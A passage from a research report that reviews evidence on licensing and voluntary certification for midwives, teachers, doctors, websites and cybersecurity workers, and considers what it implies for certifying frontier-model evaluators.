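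Some other favourable evidence also comes from the early twentieth century. Law and Kim (2005) found that fewer people died of appendicitis in states with stricter requirements for doctors. They considered this their most trustworthy result, because appendicitis occurs more or less at random. Deaths in childbirth were also less common in the stricter states. But they had only three years of data on appendicitis and two on maternal deaths, so other changes in the same states might explain both findings.

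### Wages, prices and entry

The evidence on the costs of licensing is more consistent. Kleiner and Krueger estimate that American workers with a licence earn 11% to 18% more than those without one. The European figure is lower. In *Measuring Prevalence and Labour Market Impacts of Occupational Regulation in the EU*, Koumenta and Pagliero analysed a 2015 survey of workers in every member state and found that about 22% needed a licence for their work and that licensing raised wages by about 4% on average.

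A companion paper, *Occupational Licensing in the European Union*, attributes a third of this 4% to rent, the extra pay workers receive because the licence protects them from competition. It attributes the rest to signalling, where employers pay more because they take the licence as a sign of ability. As in Spence's model, a licence can raise pay in this way without making anyone better at the work.

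Licensing also reduces the number of people in an occupation. Koumenta and Pagliero estimate that 3% to 9% more people would work in a profession if its entry requirements were less strict, which could mean up to 705,000 more jobs across the EU. They warn that such effects are hard to measure with a single survey, because licensed occupations may differ from others in many ways.

Studies of particular occupations reach similar conclusions. Kleiner and Kudrle (1992) found in *Do Tougher Licensing Provisions Limit Occupational Entry?* that higher failure rates in state dental exams deterred people from entering the profession. The burden falls more heavily on some groups than others. Testing appears to have reduced the share of new teachers who were Hispanic. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter (2024) studied the 150-hour rule for accountants in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation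 in Professional Labor Markets*. MIT Sloan, the business school where Sutherland works, summarised the study under the headline *'150-hour rule' for CPA certification causes a 26% drop in minority entrants*.

Kleiner and Soltas compared occupations that some American states license and others do not, and found that licensing raised wages but reduced employment. Clients were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset most but not all of the rise in prices. Workers and clients together still lost more than they gained. This conclusion depends on their model of the labour market, but their finding about clients is some of the better evidence that people value what a licence provides. It does not show whether the work improved or clients merely trusted it more.

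### What carries over to a voluntary licence

Most of these drawbacks arise because compulsory licences keep people out of an occupation, so a scheme that stays voluntary in practice should largely avoid them. The European survey is consistent with this. Licensed occupations had about a third fewer foreign-born workers than unregulated ones, but there was no significant difference between unregulated workers and "certified" ones, whom Koumenta and Pagliero define as people with a voluntary credential from the state or a body it appoints.

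They also found that certified workers seemed to invest more in training than licensed workers, even though nobody required it. This is encouraging for supporters of voluntary schemes, but the difference may partly be a selection effect, since people who enjoy learning are probably more likely to seek a certificate.

The midwives' success would be harder to repeat with a voluntary licence. Their licence was compulsory, so it reached untrained women who might never have chosen to take a course. A voluntary one might attract mainly people who were already careful. Nineteenth-century Sweden is a partial precedent for a voluntary scheme, because untrained attendants could still deliver babies there if no trained midwife was available. The share of births they attended fell from 60% in 1861 to 22% in 1900 as trained midwives replaced them. But Swedish municipalities had to employ trained midwives,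 which created a demand for the qualification that a voluntary scheme might not have.

A licence for frontier-model evaluators would be most likely to have similar success if beginners made serious mistakes that a short course could correct, such as testing a model without the software tools it needs. The benefit would still be hard to measure, because there would be no equivalent of the death records that showed how licensing midwives affected their clients.

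An extra year of loosely relevant study seems to have deterred some strong accounting candidates, which is a reason not to make a certificate for evaluators slow to earn. If good evaluators stayed away for the same reason, clients would find it harder to recognise them.

Kane and colleagues concluded that in New York's schools, teachers' results in their first two years predicted their later performance better than their certification status did. A certificate for evaluators could likewise be based on the quality of a candidate's past evaluations, if somebody could score them reliably.

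## Do people with voluntary certificates perform better, and is the certificate the reason?

The best evidence on voluntary certificates comes from American teachers. Those who hold the main voluntary certificate seem to be slightly better on average than other teachers, but the most careful attempt to test whether earning it improved them found no improvement. The evidence outside teaching is thinner. In one case, websites with trust seals were worse than websites without them.

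### A certificate based on samples of teaching

The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, created in 1987, certifies experienced teachers it judges accomplished. Nobody needs its certificate to teach, and only about 2% of American teachers held one in 2013–14. According to Education Next's *Defrocking the National Board*, the Board likes to compare itself to the medical specialty boards, which certify doctors who already have a state licence.

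Candidates must have taught for at least three years. In the early 2000s, examiners scored ten pieces of each candidate's work on a four-point scale. Two videos of lessons, with written commentary, made up 32% of the total. A commentary on pupils' written work made up 16%, a record of work with families and colleagues 12%, and six half-hour essays at a test centre 40%. The total ran from 87 to 437, and candidates needed 275 to pass. About half of those in Los Angeles passed at the first attempt. Candidates could retake the parts they had done badly, so about two-thirds passed eventually.

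The Board still asks for videos and samples of pupils' work. Certification now costs $1,900, plus $75 for each year in which a candidate submits work, according to NBPTS's *Paying for Certification*.

An obvious weakness of a portfolio of real work is that the candidate chooses what goes into it. *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness* (Cantrell, Fullerton and colleagues, 2008) points out that the Board cannot know how much coaching a teacher had, how often she had taught the lesson before, or how many failed videos she threw away. A frontier-model evaluator who submitted her best report would create the same problem.

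### A lottery for classes in Los Angeles

Certified teachers tend to get easier classes, which makes them look better than they are. In Los Angeles, their pupils started the year 0.15 standard deviations ahead of pupils in other classes in the same school and grade. Statistical adjustments can remove some of this bias, but nobody can be sure they remove all of it.

Cantrell and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning classes at random. They found 99 teachers who had applied to the National Board, whether or not they had passed, and paired each with a teacher in the same school and grade who had never applied and had at least three years' experience. The head teacher named two classes that either teacher could take, and the school district decided by lottery who would teach which. At the end of the year, 85% of pupils were still with the teacher assigned to them by the lottery.

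The table compares the applicants' pupils with the pupils of teachers who had never applied, using that year's test scores. The differences are in standard deviations, adjusted for pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. The last two rows cover other Los Angeles teachers, whose classes the head teachers had allocated in the usual way.

| Subject and how teachers got their classes | Certified teachers | Unsuccessful applicants |
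|---|---|---|
| Maths, by lottery | 0.05 higher (not significant) | 0.17 lower |
| Language arts, by lottery | 0.06 higher (not significant) | 0.13 lower |
| Maths, usual way | 0.01 higher (not significant) | 0.07 lower (borderline) |
| Language arts, usual way | 0.01 higher (not significant) | 0.02 lower (not significant) |

The Board was therefore fairly good at telling applicants apart. In the lottery, the maths gap between successful and unsuccessful applicants was 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. But a head teacher choosing between a certified teacher and one who had never applied would have learned much less from the certificate, because the average applicant was about as good as the average non-applicant.

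Many weak candidates applied in Los Angeles, whereas in Spence's model they stay away. The district raised certified teachers' salaries by 7.5%, and by another 7.5% if they did 92 hours of extra work such as mentoring. Even a teacher with a modest chance of passing therefore had good reason to apply. Cantrell and colleagues add that teachers seemed bad at predicting whether they would pass.

The lottery is too small to rule out a useful difference between certified teachers and non-applicants. Based on the standard error, certified teachers' true advantage in maths could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.14. The Board commissioned the study, although the results were not very favourable to it.

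### Larger studies find a small gap

*Can Teacher Quality Be Effectively Assessed?* (Goldhaber and Anthony, 2007) compared many more teachers, in North Carolina, but without a lottery. Pupils of certified teachers scored about 0.05 standard deviations higher in maths than pupils of teachers who had never applied, and 0.09 higher than pupils of unsuccessful applicants.

*New Evidence on National Board Certification as a Signal of Teacher Quality* (Horoi and Bhai, 2018) compares twins and siblings in the same state. If one twin has a certified teacher and the other does not, differences between their parents cannot explain the difference in their scores. Pupils with a certified teacher scored about 0.04 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.01 higher in reading. The maths difference would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd.

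Studies can easily overstate the certainty of such small differences if they treat 25 pupils taught by one teacher as 25 separate tests of certification. William Sanders, a statistician who pioneered the measurement of teachers by their pupils' progress, allowed for this in his study of more than 800 North Carolina teachers. According to Cantrell and colleagues, his estimates for maths were about as large as Goldhaber and Anthony's, but most were not statistically significant. Teachers with the same certification status differed from each other far more than the groups did. Education Week's *Student Achievement* (2006) reported that the Board published a summary of the study only after a blogger pressed for it, and did not intend to release the rest.

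The federal What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research, found that only five of the 38 studies it examined met its standards, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Is National Board Certification Worth the Investment* (2018). The Clearinghouse described the effects on maths as mixed and found no discernible effect on English.

Together, these studies suggest that certified teachers are slightly better than non-applicants at raising maths scores, and perhaps reading scores too. Other benefits could have been missed, because a National Academies review of the evidence found only one study of anything besides achievement, such as pupils' motivation or attendance.

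### Do teachers improve by earning the certificate?

The Los Angeles lottery cannot show whether earning the certificate improved anyone, because it allocated pupils rather than certificates.

Goldhaber and Anthony examined the training effect by comparing teachers who had not yet applied with those who were applying or had finished. Studies of this kind usually find that teachers do slightly worse in the year they apply, perhaps because the portfolio takes time away from their classes. Their findings for later years conflict. Because these studies compare different people at each stage, a difference between the groups may not come from the certification process. For example, the teachers who applied in 1998 may have been keener than those who waited until 2002.

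Barrow, Cavalluzzo and colleagues (2020), in *The Signaling, Screening, and Human Capital Effects of National Board Certification*, compared each teacher with herself instead. They used test scores from high schools in Chicago and Kentucky. In simplified form, their model is

S_after = β₀ + β₁S_before + δ₁Applying + δ₂Applied + v_j + other factors + ε

where S_before and S_after are a pupil's scores before and after being taught by teacher j. Applying is 1 if the teacher is going through the process, and Applied is 1 if she has finished, whether or not she passed. The term v_j absorbs everything about the teacher that stays the same over time, including natural ability. The coefficient δ₂ therefore measures how much better her pupils do after the process than her earlier pupils did before she applied.

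In Chicago, the estimates of δ₂ were all close to zero, and most were slightly negative. Given the standard errors, an improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely. The Kentucky estimates were also near zero, but they were much less precise because few teachers there changed status during the study. A useful improvement there is still possible.

Chicago officials told applicants to expect 300 to 400 hours of work. Barrow and colleagues note that the process has many features of good professional training, since it lasts for months and makes teachers analyse lessons they taught their own pupils, but that the Board did not design it as training. Teachers who film and describe their lessons may get too little advice on how to teach differently, and the examiners' verdict comes long after the lesson.

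The teachers were also experienced and already licensed. In Los Angeles, the average applicant had taught for 13 years. They probably had less to learn than the untrained midwives who benefited from compulsory licensing.

Barrow and colleagues' data also show how misleading a simple comparison can be. Chicago ninth-graders with a certified teacher scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than those without one, even after adjusting for their own earlier scores. After further adjusting for the pupils' school and the strength of the teacher's other pupils, the difference fell to 0.002. In the tenth and eleventh grades, it fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Barrow and colleagues suspect that schools may know more about older pupils and use that knowledge when allocating classes, so even the 0.05 may not be entirely due to the teacher.

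### Do better teachers reach more pupils?

A sorting effect is hard to achieve in schools because a certified teacher cannot take on twice as many pupils. If she moves to another class, other pupils get the teacher she replaced. The average pupil gains only if the certificate keeps good teachers in the profession, attracts more of them, or moves them to classes where they make a bigger difference.

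Los Angeles was spending about $7 million a year on its certified teachers by 2005. Cantrell and colleagues doubted that the spending had much effect on which teachers stayed, since people who have taught for 13 years seldom leave. They suggested assessing teachers in their first three years, when a district can still turn down the weakest.

In Chicago, certified teachers mostly taught pupils who were already ahead. Ninth-graders with a certified teacher started about 0.6 standard deviations above those whose teachers had never applied for certification. Since 2007, Washington State has paid a bonus to draw certified teachers to schools that had few of them. Education Week (2015) called the approach promising but costly.

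Certified teachers may also pass on their skills by supervising trainees. *National Board Certification as a Signal of Cooperating Teacher Quality* (Goldhaber, Krieg and colleagues, 2025) found that certified teachers were considerably more likely to host trainees, and that schools were slightly more likely to hire those trainees within three years. However, the trainees did not consistently raise test scores more than other new teachers did. Schools were using the certificate to choose mentors, but the teachers they chose were not reliably better at mentoring.

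Los Angeles's own records also predicted teachers' results better than the Board's score did. For every standard deviation by which a teacher's earlier pupils had beaten expectations, her pupils in the lottery scored 0.20 standard deviations higher in maths. The equivalent figure for the Board's score was 0.11, and after Cantrell and colleagues accounted for a teacher's past results, her Board score did not significantly predict her future ones. Clients of frontier-model evaluators have no comparable records, so an equally accurate certificate would be more useful to them than it was to Los Angeles.

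### Doctors who had to renew

Most American doctors earn voluntary certification from one of 24 specialty boards after getting their compulsory licence. In *Specialty Board Certification and Clinical Outcomes*, Sharp and colleagues (2002) reviewed research on whether these doctors' patients do better. Of the 33 findings they considered sound enough to include, 16 showed better results for certified doctors, three showed worse results and 14 showed no difference. This suggests that certified doctors are better on average, but most of these studies could not separate the effect of the certificate from that of the extra years of specialist training doctors need to sit the exam.

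Two 2014 studies in JAMA tested whether doctors perform better when they have to renew their certificates. The American Board of Internal Medicine used to certify doctors for life, but those certified from 1990 onwards had to renew every ten years. Doctors certified just before and just after the change should otherwise be similar, so comparing them is close to an experiment.

Gray and colleagues (2014) compared doctors certified in 1989, who were exempt from renewing their certificates, with doctors certified in 1991, who had to renew. They followed the doctors' Medicare patients before and after the renewal requirement took effect for the second group. Hospital admissions that good routine care can often prevent rose by about the same amount in both groups. The cost of care grew about 2.5% less among patients whose doctors had to renew. That is a benefit if those patients had fewer unnecessary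 tests, but not if they missed care they needed. Several of the researchers worked for the board that issues the certificate.

Hayes and colleagues (2014) studied 105 doctors at four medical centres for military veterans. They used ten measures of routine care, such as whether patients' blood pressure was under control, and found no significant difference between doctors who had to renew their certificates and those who did not. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The exempt doctors were also older, so the two groups were less alike than those in Gray and colleagues' study.

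The two JAMA studies show only that compulsory renewal had little measurable effect on patients' health. All the doctors in them had passed the original exam, so we can't infer from the results whether certified doctors are better than uncertified ones, or whether preparing for that exam improved the doctors who took it.

### Certificates that change little

Texas opticians could earn a voluntary certificate while some other states required a licence. *Private Certification as an Alternative to Occupational Licensing* (Bhai and Norris, 2018) reports that Timmons and Mills (2015) found no evidence that the certificate raised opticians' wages. They also found no difference in quality between certified opticians in Texas and opticians in states that required no licence.

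If customers had valued the certificate, they should have been willing to pay more for certified opticians. They may not have valued it because they had never heard of it, or because they could already judge whether their glasses fitted. Opticians usually fill someone else's prescription, so their skill may make little visible difference. The states being compared also differ in other ways, so the result is only weak evidence that the certificate conveyed nothing.

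Customers seem to care about certificates in online labour markets, where they hire strangers for short jobs. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2019), in *Do Digital Skill Certificates Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, studied freelancers on a platform that offered voluntary skill tests. Freelancers earned more after passing a test, mostly because they won higher-value projects rather than more projects.

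Kässi and Lehdonvirta concluded that the tests reduced employers' uncertainty but did not make the freelancers more productive. They also found that people in a weaker position in the market took more tests. This reverses the usual selection effect, perhaps because established freelancers can rely on their reviews. The study tracked earnings, so it cannot show whether employers received better work.

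### A seal that pointed the wrong way

In the early 2000s, websites could display a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than half a million popular sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software downloaded files from each site to look for spyware and entered a new email address in the site's forms to see whether spam followed. According to SiteAdvisor's data, 5.4% of the sites TRUSTe had certified were untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

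Sites with something to sell may be more likely both to buy a seal and to be untrustworthy, so Edelman repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only. The seal was still a bad sign. The rival BBBOnline seal, which had somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to be a mildly good sign.

Most certified sites were still trustworthy. But a dubious site can use a seal to benefit from the reputation of the honest sites that display it, while an honest, well-known shop has little need of one. If the certifier checks applicants only lightly, dubious sites get certified. Spence's condition fails here because the seal was no harder for bad sites to obtain than for good ones, and the bad sites had more to gain from it.

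TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies or practices first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site that began with terrible practices could improve enough to get the seal and still be worse than the average uncertified site. TRUSTe's figures are about a training effect, whereas customers want to know how the site compares with others. SiteAdvisor also looked for spyware and spam, while TRUSTe mainly checked how sites handled personal information, so the same site could get different results from each.

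### The studies side by side

Differences for teachers are in standard deviations of their pupils' scores.

| Study | Design | Gap between holders and others | Evidence of a training effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantrell and colleagues | Lottery for classes within 99 pairs of teachers | Maths 0.05 above non-applicants (not significant), 0.22 above unsuccessful applicants | Not tested |
| Goldhaber and Anthony | Adjusted comparison of teachers, including those at different stages of applying | Maths 0.05 above non-applicants, 0.09 above unsuccessful applicants | No clear improvement |
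| Horoi and Bhai | Twins and siblings with different teachers | Maths 0.04, reading 0.01 | Not tested |
| Barrow and colleagues | Adjusted comparison of teachers, and the same teachers before and after applying | 0.00 to 0.05 across subjects | None found |
| Sharp and colleagues | Review of studies of specialist doctors | Certified doctors better in 16 of 33 findings, worse in 3 | Not tested |
| Gray and colleagues | Doctors who had to renew and doctors exempt by date | Not tested, as all were certified | No effect of renewal on preventable admissions, slightly slower growth in costs |
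| Hayes and colleagues | Doctors who had to renew and doctors exempt by date | Not tested, as all were certified | No effect of renewal found |
| Timmons and Mills | Certified Texas opticians and opticians in unlicensed states | None found in pay or quality | Not tested |
| Kässi and Lehdonvirta | Online freelancers before and after passing skill tests | Higher earnings after passing, quality of work not compared | No rise in productivity |
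| Edelman | Websites with and without a trust seal | Certified sites more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy | Not tested |

### What the better certificates have in common

The National Board's certificate was a mildly good sign and TRUSTe's was a bad one. This may be because the Board examines samples of work, fails many more people and collects its fee whatever the result. No study has compared otherwise similar certificates with and without these features, so most of what follows is inferred from a handful of schemes.

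Samples of real work have the most direct support, because Cantrell and colleagues tested which parts of the Board's assessment predicted pupils' scores. In maths, the videos of lessons were informative but the commentary on pupils' work was not. The essays written at a test centre were also informative, so the results do not favour work samples over exams in general. The Board had weighted the parts by professional judgement, and Cantrell and colleagues estimated that different weights could roughly double the score's ability to predict teachers' results. A certifier of evaluators should expect its first guess at the weights to be wrong, and keep the separate scores so that it can correct the weights later.

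A low pass rate helps only if the people who apply are reasonably good. In Los Angeles, half the Board's candidates failed at the first attempt, yet those who passed were not clearly better than teachers who had never applied. A stricter standard would have made certificate holders stand out more. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the top half scores 0.8 standard deviations above the average candidate, and the average person in the top fifth scores 1.4 above. Based on the lottery's figure of 0.11, their pupils would score about 0.09 and 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths than the average candidate's pupils.

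A stricter standard leaves clients with fewer certified people to choose from, which matters in a field like frontier-model evaluation, where skilled people are scarce. Cantrell and colleagues suggest awarding several levels instead of a single pass, which would give clients more information without failing any more candidates.

Retakes can undo some of the benefit of a demanding exam. Many Los Angeles candidates who had just missed the pass mark retook a few parts and ended up just above it. Their pupils had tended to make less progress than those of other teachers with similar final scores. A study of Washington State also found that a candidate's first attempt was more informative than later ones, according to the Fordham Institute's *National Board Certification and Teacher Effectiveness*. The Board counts each candidate's highest score on each part and gives candidates five years to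 pass, as NBPTS's *Score Release FAQs* (2025) explains. A certifier could allow retakes but also publish the first score.

The evidence for renewal is weaker than its popularity suggests. The JAMA studies found little benefit to patients from making doctors renew, and nobody seems to have tested whether renewal keeps National Board teachers up to standard. But AI changes much faster than medicine or teaching. An evaluator who passed an exam in 2023 may never have tested a model that can work on its own for hours. The case for renewing evaluators' certificates therefore rests on the speed of change in AI rather than on any measured benefit in other fields.

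Edelman (2006) blamed weak standards partly on certifiers that earn money for each certificate they issue and nothing for rejections. This is plausible, but he compared websites, not ways of paying certifiers. The National Board avoids the problem by charging for the assessment instead of the certificate. However, it also charges $475 to retake most parts, so it earns more when people fail and try again. A certifier of evaluators that charged one fee covering every attempt would have no financial reason to pass weak candidates or encourage retakes.

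## Do cybersecurity certificates show who can do the work?

Cybersecurity has so many voluntary certificates that the US Department of Homeland Security built a searchable catalogue of them, according to *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter of a 2013 National Academies Press report on the security workforce. But hardly any research measures whether certificate holders do better work. In *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity*, Sherman, Herman and colleagues (2020) listed the main exams and knew of no scientific study of the properties of any of them. NICE (2022), a US government programme for cybersecurity education, still listed finding evidence of the value of credentials among its tasks.

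### Knowing the answers and breaking in

Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses. Some frontier-model evaluators do closely related work when they test a model's hacking abilities.

Two well-known security certificates have very different exams. CISSP (Certified Information Systems Security Professional) covers security in general, and Sherman and colleagues describe its exam as mostly informational, meaning it tests what candidates know. OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) requires a 24-hour practical exam in penetration testing.

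Multiple-choice exams let a certifier compare many candidates against the same standard at low cost, as Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) point out in a discussion paper for NICE. At the workshops behind the 2013 report, some employers and officials thought CISSP was useful for checking that an applicant had a minimum of knowledge, but others knew many highly qualified people without it. CISSP is therefore reasonable evidence that a penetration tester knows the field's vocabulary, but it does not show that she can find a weakness she has not been told about.

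Written questions can test reasoning as well as facts. In one of Sherman and colleagues' scenarios, Bob gets an email from his manager, Alice, who is travelling for a sales presentation. She writes that the airline has lost her luggage and asks him to send the technical specifications of a new product. Some students suggested emailing them, without considering that somebody might be impersonating Alice. Good questions like this are hard to write. Sherman and colleagues started in 2014, expecting that 25 questions would not be difficult, and six years later they were still validating two tests of that length. Employers said they wanted such a test for hiring, but the team had designed its tests to compare teaching methods.

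Passing OSCP is better evidence of a penetration tester's skill, because candidates have to break into machines. The exam still leaves out parts of the job. Candidates know that the examiners have planted weaknesses for them to find, whereas most machines on a client's network may be secure. Crashing an exam machine also harms nobody, but on a client's network a careless scan can slow down live services and an attack on a database can destroy records.

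Practical exams are also harder to mark. Morris and colleagues ask whether the candidate did the work herself and whether another expert would have given it the same score. Practical exams, like most security certificates, are usually pass or fail, so a client cannot tell an outstanding holder from one who only just passed.

OSCP probably predicts penetration testers' job performance better than CISSP does, but the argument for this is based on the exam's resemblance to the job. Resemblance is not a perfect guide, because in the Los Angeles study of teachers, written essays predicted pupils' results as well as videos of lessons did.

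### Ten penetration testers on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured what certificate holders could do on a real network. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The participants had up to ten hours of active work over four days. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task by itself, attacked the same network.

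For each valid weakness, participants earned points for how hard it was to detect (D), how hard it was to exploit (E) and how much damage it could do (W, from 1 to 8):

Score = D + E + W if the participant exploited it

Score = D − 0.2E + W if the participant only confirmed that it existed

Someone who exploited a critical weakness with D = 2, E = 5 and W = 8 therefore earned 15 points, while someone who only confirmed it earned 9.

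The ten people scored between 25.4 and 111.4. The best version of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, scored 95.2 and beat nine of them. At least nine of the ten people held a security certificate, so the study cannot compare holders with non-holders.

At least four participants held OSCP. They scored 68.4, 65.0, 26.4 and 25.4, which placed them fourth, fifth, ninth and tenth among the humans. A client who knew only that these testers had passed OSCP could not have told the high scorers from the low ones.

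These results do not show that OSCP is a bad sign, because the four known OSCP holders may have been less experienced than the other participants. When participants rated their own hacking skill out of ten, all four holders chose 6, while everyone else chose 7 or 8. The holders might also have done even worse without preparing for the exam. The study cannot rule this out because it did not test anyone before and after that preparation.

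Four scores are also too few to estimate how good OSCP holders are on average. If the four were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the average holder's score would run from about 9 to 84, which is nearly as wide as the range of all ten human scores. A study would need roughly 63 holders and 63 non-holders to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a standard deviation, or about 14 points, between the two groups' averages. Paying them $2,000 each would cost about $250,000. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for proper hypothesis tests.

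The ranking also depends on the scoring rules. The person who came third among the humans had 64 points for severity to the overall winner's 44, and would have beaten the winner if only severity had counted, as it might for a client who wants to know about the most dangerous weaknesses first. Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded technical difficulty more than ordinary penetration tests do. The test was also shorter than most engagements, which last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about it and let through some actions they would normally have blocked.

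The best participants combined automated scans with their own careful analysis, while weaker ones relied too much on the tools and did not check the results. A written exam cannot reveal this habit, but a practical exam could if the examiners looked at how candidates worked as well as which machines they broke into.

The agents' results also show how an exam can miss differences that matter on a live network. ARTEMIS running on GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. CyAgent, a simpler agent running on the same model, solved 45.9%, and the researchers attributed the difference to chance. But on the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. ARTEMIS could keep working for the full ten hours and follow several leads at once, while CyAgent stopped after less than two hours. Those abilities matter little in a short exercise on one machine.

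ARTEMIS missed several weaknesses that humans found. The researchers then gave it hints about where to look for four of them, and with enough help it found all four. Its main difficulty was recognising a promising target rather than exploiting it. If the same is true of people, an exam that points candidates to a few vulnerable machines removes much of the difficulty.

### Hiring demand and pay

Lin and colleagues nevertheless call certificates reliable indicators of competence, citing surveys of employers and salaries. In one survey, 97% of IT decision-makers said certified staff added value to their organisation. A ranking of the certificates employers most wanted put OSCP sixth. OSCP holders reported earning between $63,000 and $152,000 a year.

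These figures do not measure how well anyone works. Employers may want certified staff because a client asks for them, or because the certificate helps narrow down applicants. Nor do the salary figures show that OSCP holders earn more than others. Lin and colleagues elsewhere give the average pay of an American penetration tester as $125,034, which is well inside the range for OSCP holders. Even if holders did earn more, this could be true without the training having improved their skills, as in Spence's model.

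### When a language model passes the exam

*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested language models on questions from industry security exams. The researchers collected the questions from websites where candidates share exam material, checked the answers, and removed questions that used images or unusual formats. They used 80% as a typical pass mark. They did not test the models on CISSP or OSCP.

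| Exam | What the questions cover | Results against the 80% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco networking | General networking and security | The top models pass |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | Concepts in the security of industrial systems | Many top models pass |
| ISA/IEC 62443 | Terms and methods of a formal standard for industrial security | One model passes, with 81% |
| Fortinet NSE | How to configure one company's products | No model passes, and the best scores 62.4% |

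The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may also pass the last two exams. About half the questions were easy by Keppler and colleagues' definition, meaning that at least two of three very small models answered them correctly.

A written cybersecurity exam can still be useful for people even if a language model passes it. The exam doesn't directly test whether someone can secure a network, but employers infer that a person who passes can, because people usually pick up other skills while learning the answers. That inference is much weaker for a language model, which may have learned the answers from text without ever doing the work.

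GPT-5 was among the highest scorers in Keppler and colleagues' tests, but on Lin and colleagues' network its score ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on which agent software ran it. With two other agents it found nothing, because one refused the task and the other stalled early. The model had the same knowledge each time, so something besides knowledge accounted for the difference in results.

The inference can fail for people too. Anyone can visit the websites that Keppler and colleagues used, memorise the questions, and perhaps pass without learning much else. A candidate who can consult a language model during an unsupervised exam may need no knowledge at all.

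Even an honest pass may be less useful to an employer than it used to be. A certificate showing that a tester has memorised facts does little to distinguish her from an uncertified colleague who can get the same facts from a model in seconds. Both still need to know enough to notice when the model is wrong, and a written exam could try to test for this. For a certificate in frontier-model evaluation, questions about terminology and well-known methods would probably be the easiest to write and the first to lose their value.

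### When is it too early to create a profession?

Even a good exam can be premature if the work is still changing quickly. The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) advised governments and employers to professionalise a cybersecurity occupation only if it is well defined and stable, its workforce has deficiencies that professionalisation could help to remedy, and the benefits exceed the costs. It concluded that cybersecurity as a whole was too broad and too young to professionalise, though some specialities might be ready sooner.

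Two of the drawbacks come from writing a standard down. It may be out of date by the time everyone has agreed on it, which the Council called obsolescence. People may also stop learning anything the exam does not cover, which it called ossification. The Council also worried about "false certainty", because an employer who relies on certificates may overlook a self-taught hacker who is better than the certified applicants. It suggested that encouraging certificates rather than requiring them might improve quality in the long run without restricting the supply of workers too much.

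Licensing was even further off. According to National Academies Press, a licensed civil engineer can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand under stated conditions, but nobody has equivalent knowledge about software. Security workers also face opponents who adapt to their defences. Similarly, frontier-model evaluators cannot yet say with an engineer's confidence that a model is safe under stated conditions.

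The British government was more optimistic about how stable the field is. Its *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (January 2022) noted that attackers still exploited old weaknesses such as poor passwords, so the ways to prevent attacks had changed less than the technology. Lin and colleagues' results partly support this, since most of their human participants found servers that still had the manufacturer's default password. An exam could safely include such basics and would need frequent updating only for newer material.

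### The UK asks its security workers

The consultation was about how to strengthen the UK Cyber Security Council, a professional body launched with government funding in 2021. One option was to ban people without an approved qualification from essential work such as penetration testing. The government thought it was too early for this and preferred to protect job titles without restricting the work, as New York does for athletic trainers.

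The UK government's response (2022) reported 680 replies, 584 from individuals and 96 from organisations. Overall, 55% opposed exploring a future ban on unqualified work, and 60% opposed making people meet the Council's standards before using a job title. Respondents worried that regulation would worsen the shortage of skilled workers, keep out experienced people without certificates, and fail to keep up with the field.

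Most organisations favoured exploring regulation by activity (52%) and creating a central register (57%), while most individuals opposed both. Organisations pressed for tighter rules more than practitioners did, although Friedman expected the pressure to come from practitioners. This may be because many practitioners expected to pay for their own qualifications. People chose whether to reply, so the percentages may not represent the whole profession.

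It was also unclear whether employers would act on the new titles. Among organisations that answered as employers, 34% said they would give priority to people with a recognised title and 40% said they would not. Only 34% would pay more for someone with a regulated title. Titles cannot produce a sorting effect if employers ignore them, although some employers might have changed their minds after seeing the standards in use.

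In June 2022 the government decided not to regulate. Instead, the Council would award three levels of recognition (associate, principal and chartered) in each of 16 specialisms and list the holders on a voluntary register. The government had warned in the consultation that a similar voluntary approach had failed to establish professional standards, and it kept the option of regulating later if too few people sought recognition.

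The UK government also planned to use its power as an employer. In 2024 it committed to matching public-sector security careers to the Council's titles by 2025, according to ISACA, a professional body with an interest in certification. The government's *A new cyber profession for government* (2026) describes a cyber profession within government with common standards. This could create demand for a voluntary credential, much as Swedish municipalities did for trained midwives.

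### A voluntary certificate that became a job requirement

The US Department of Defense's Directive 8570 required CISSP certification for staff who performed "information assurance functions", according to National Academies Press, although the department was reviewing its requirements in 2013. People without CISSP could still legally work in security elsewhere, but for these jobs the voluntary certificate had become close to a compulsory licence.

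An employer's requirement for certificates, like the early midwives' licences, reaches people who would never have chosen to qualify. It also gives weaker candidates a much stronger reason to keep trying until they pass. According to National Academies Press, certificates can indicate interest in the field and commitment to it, but they are a weaker sign of either when an employer requires them.

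An employer's policy on certification may also have little to do with skill. Two American federal organisations described opposite policies for their digital forensics experts, who examine computers for evidence and testify about it in court. One wanted all its experts certified so that courts would find them more credible. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail the exam, and an opposing lawyer could then use the failure to discredit her.

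## What must AI auditors and evaluators show today to be recognised?

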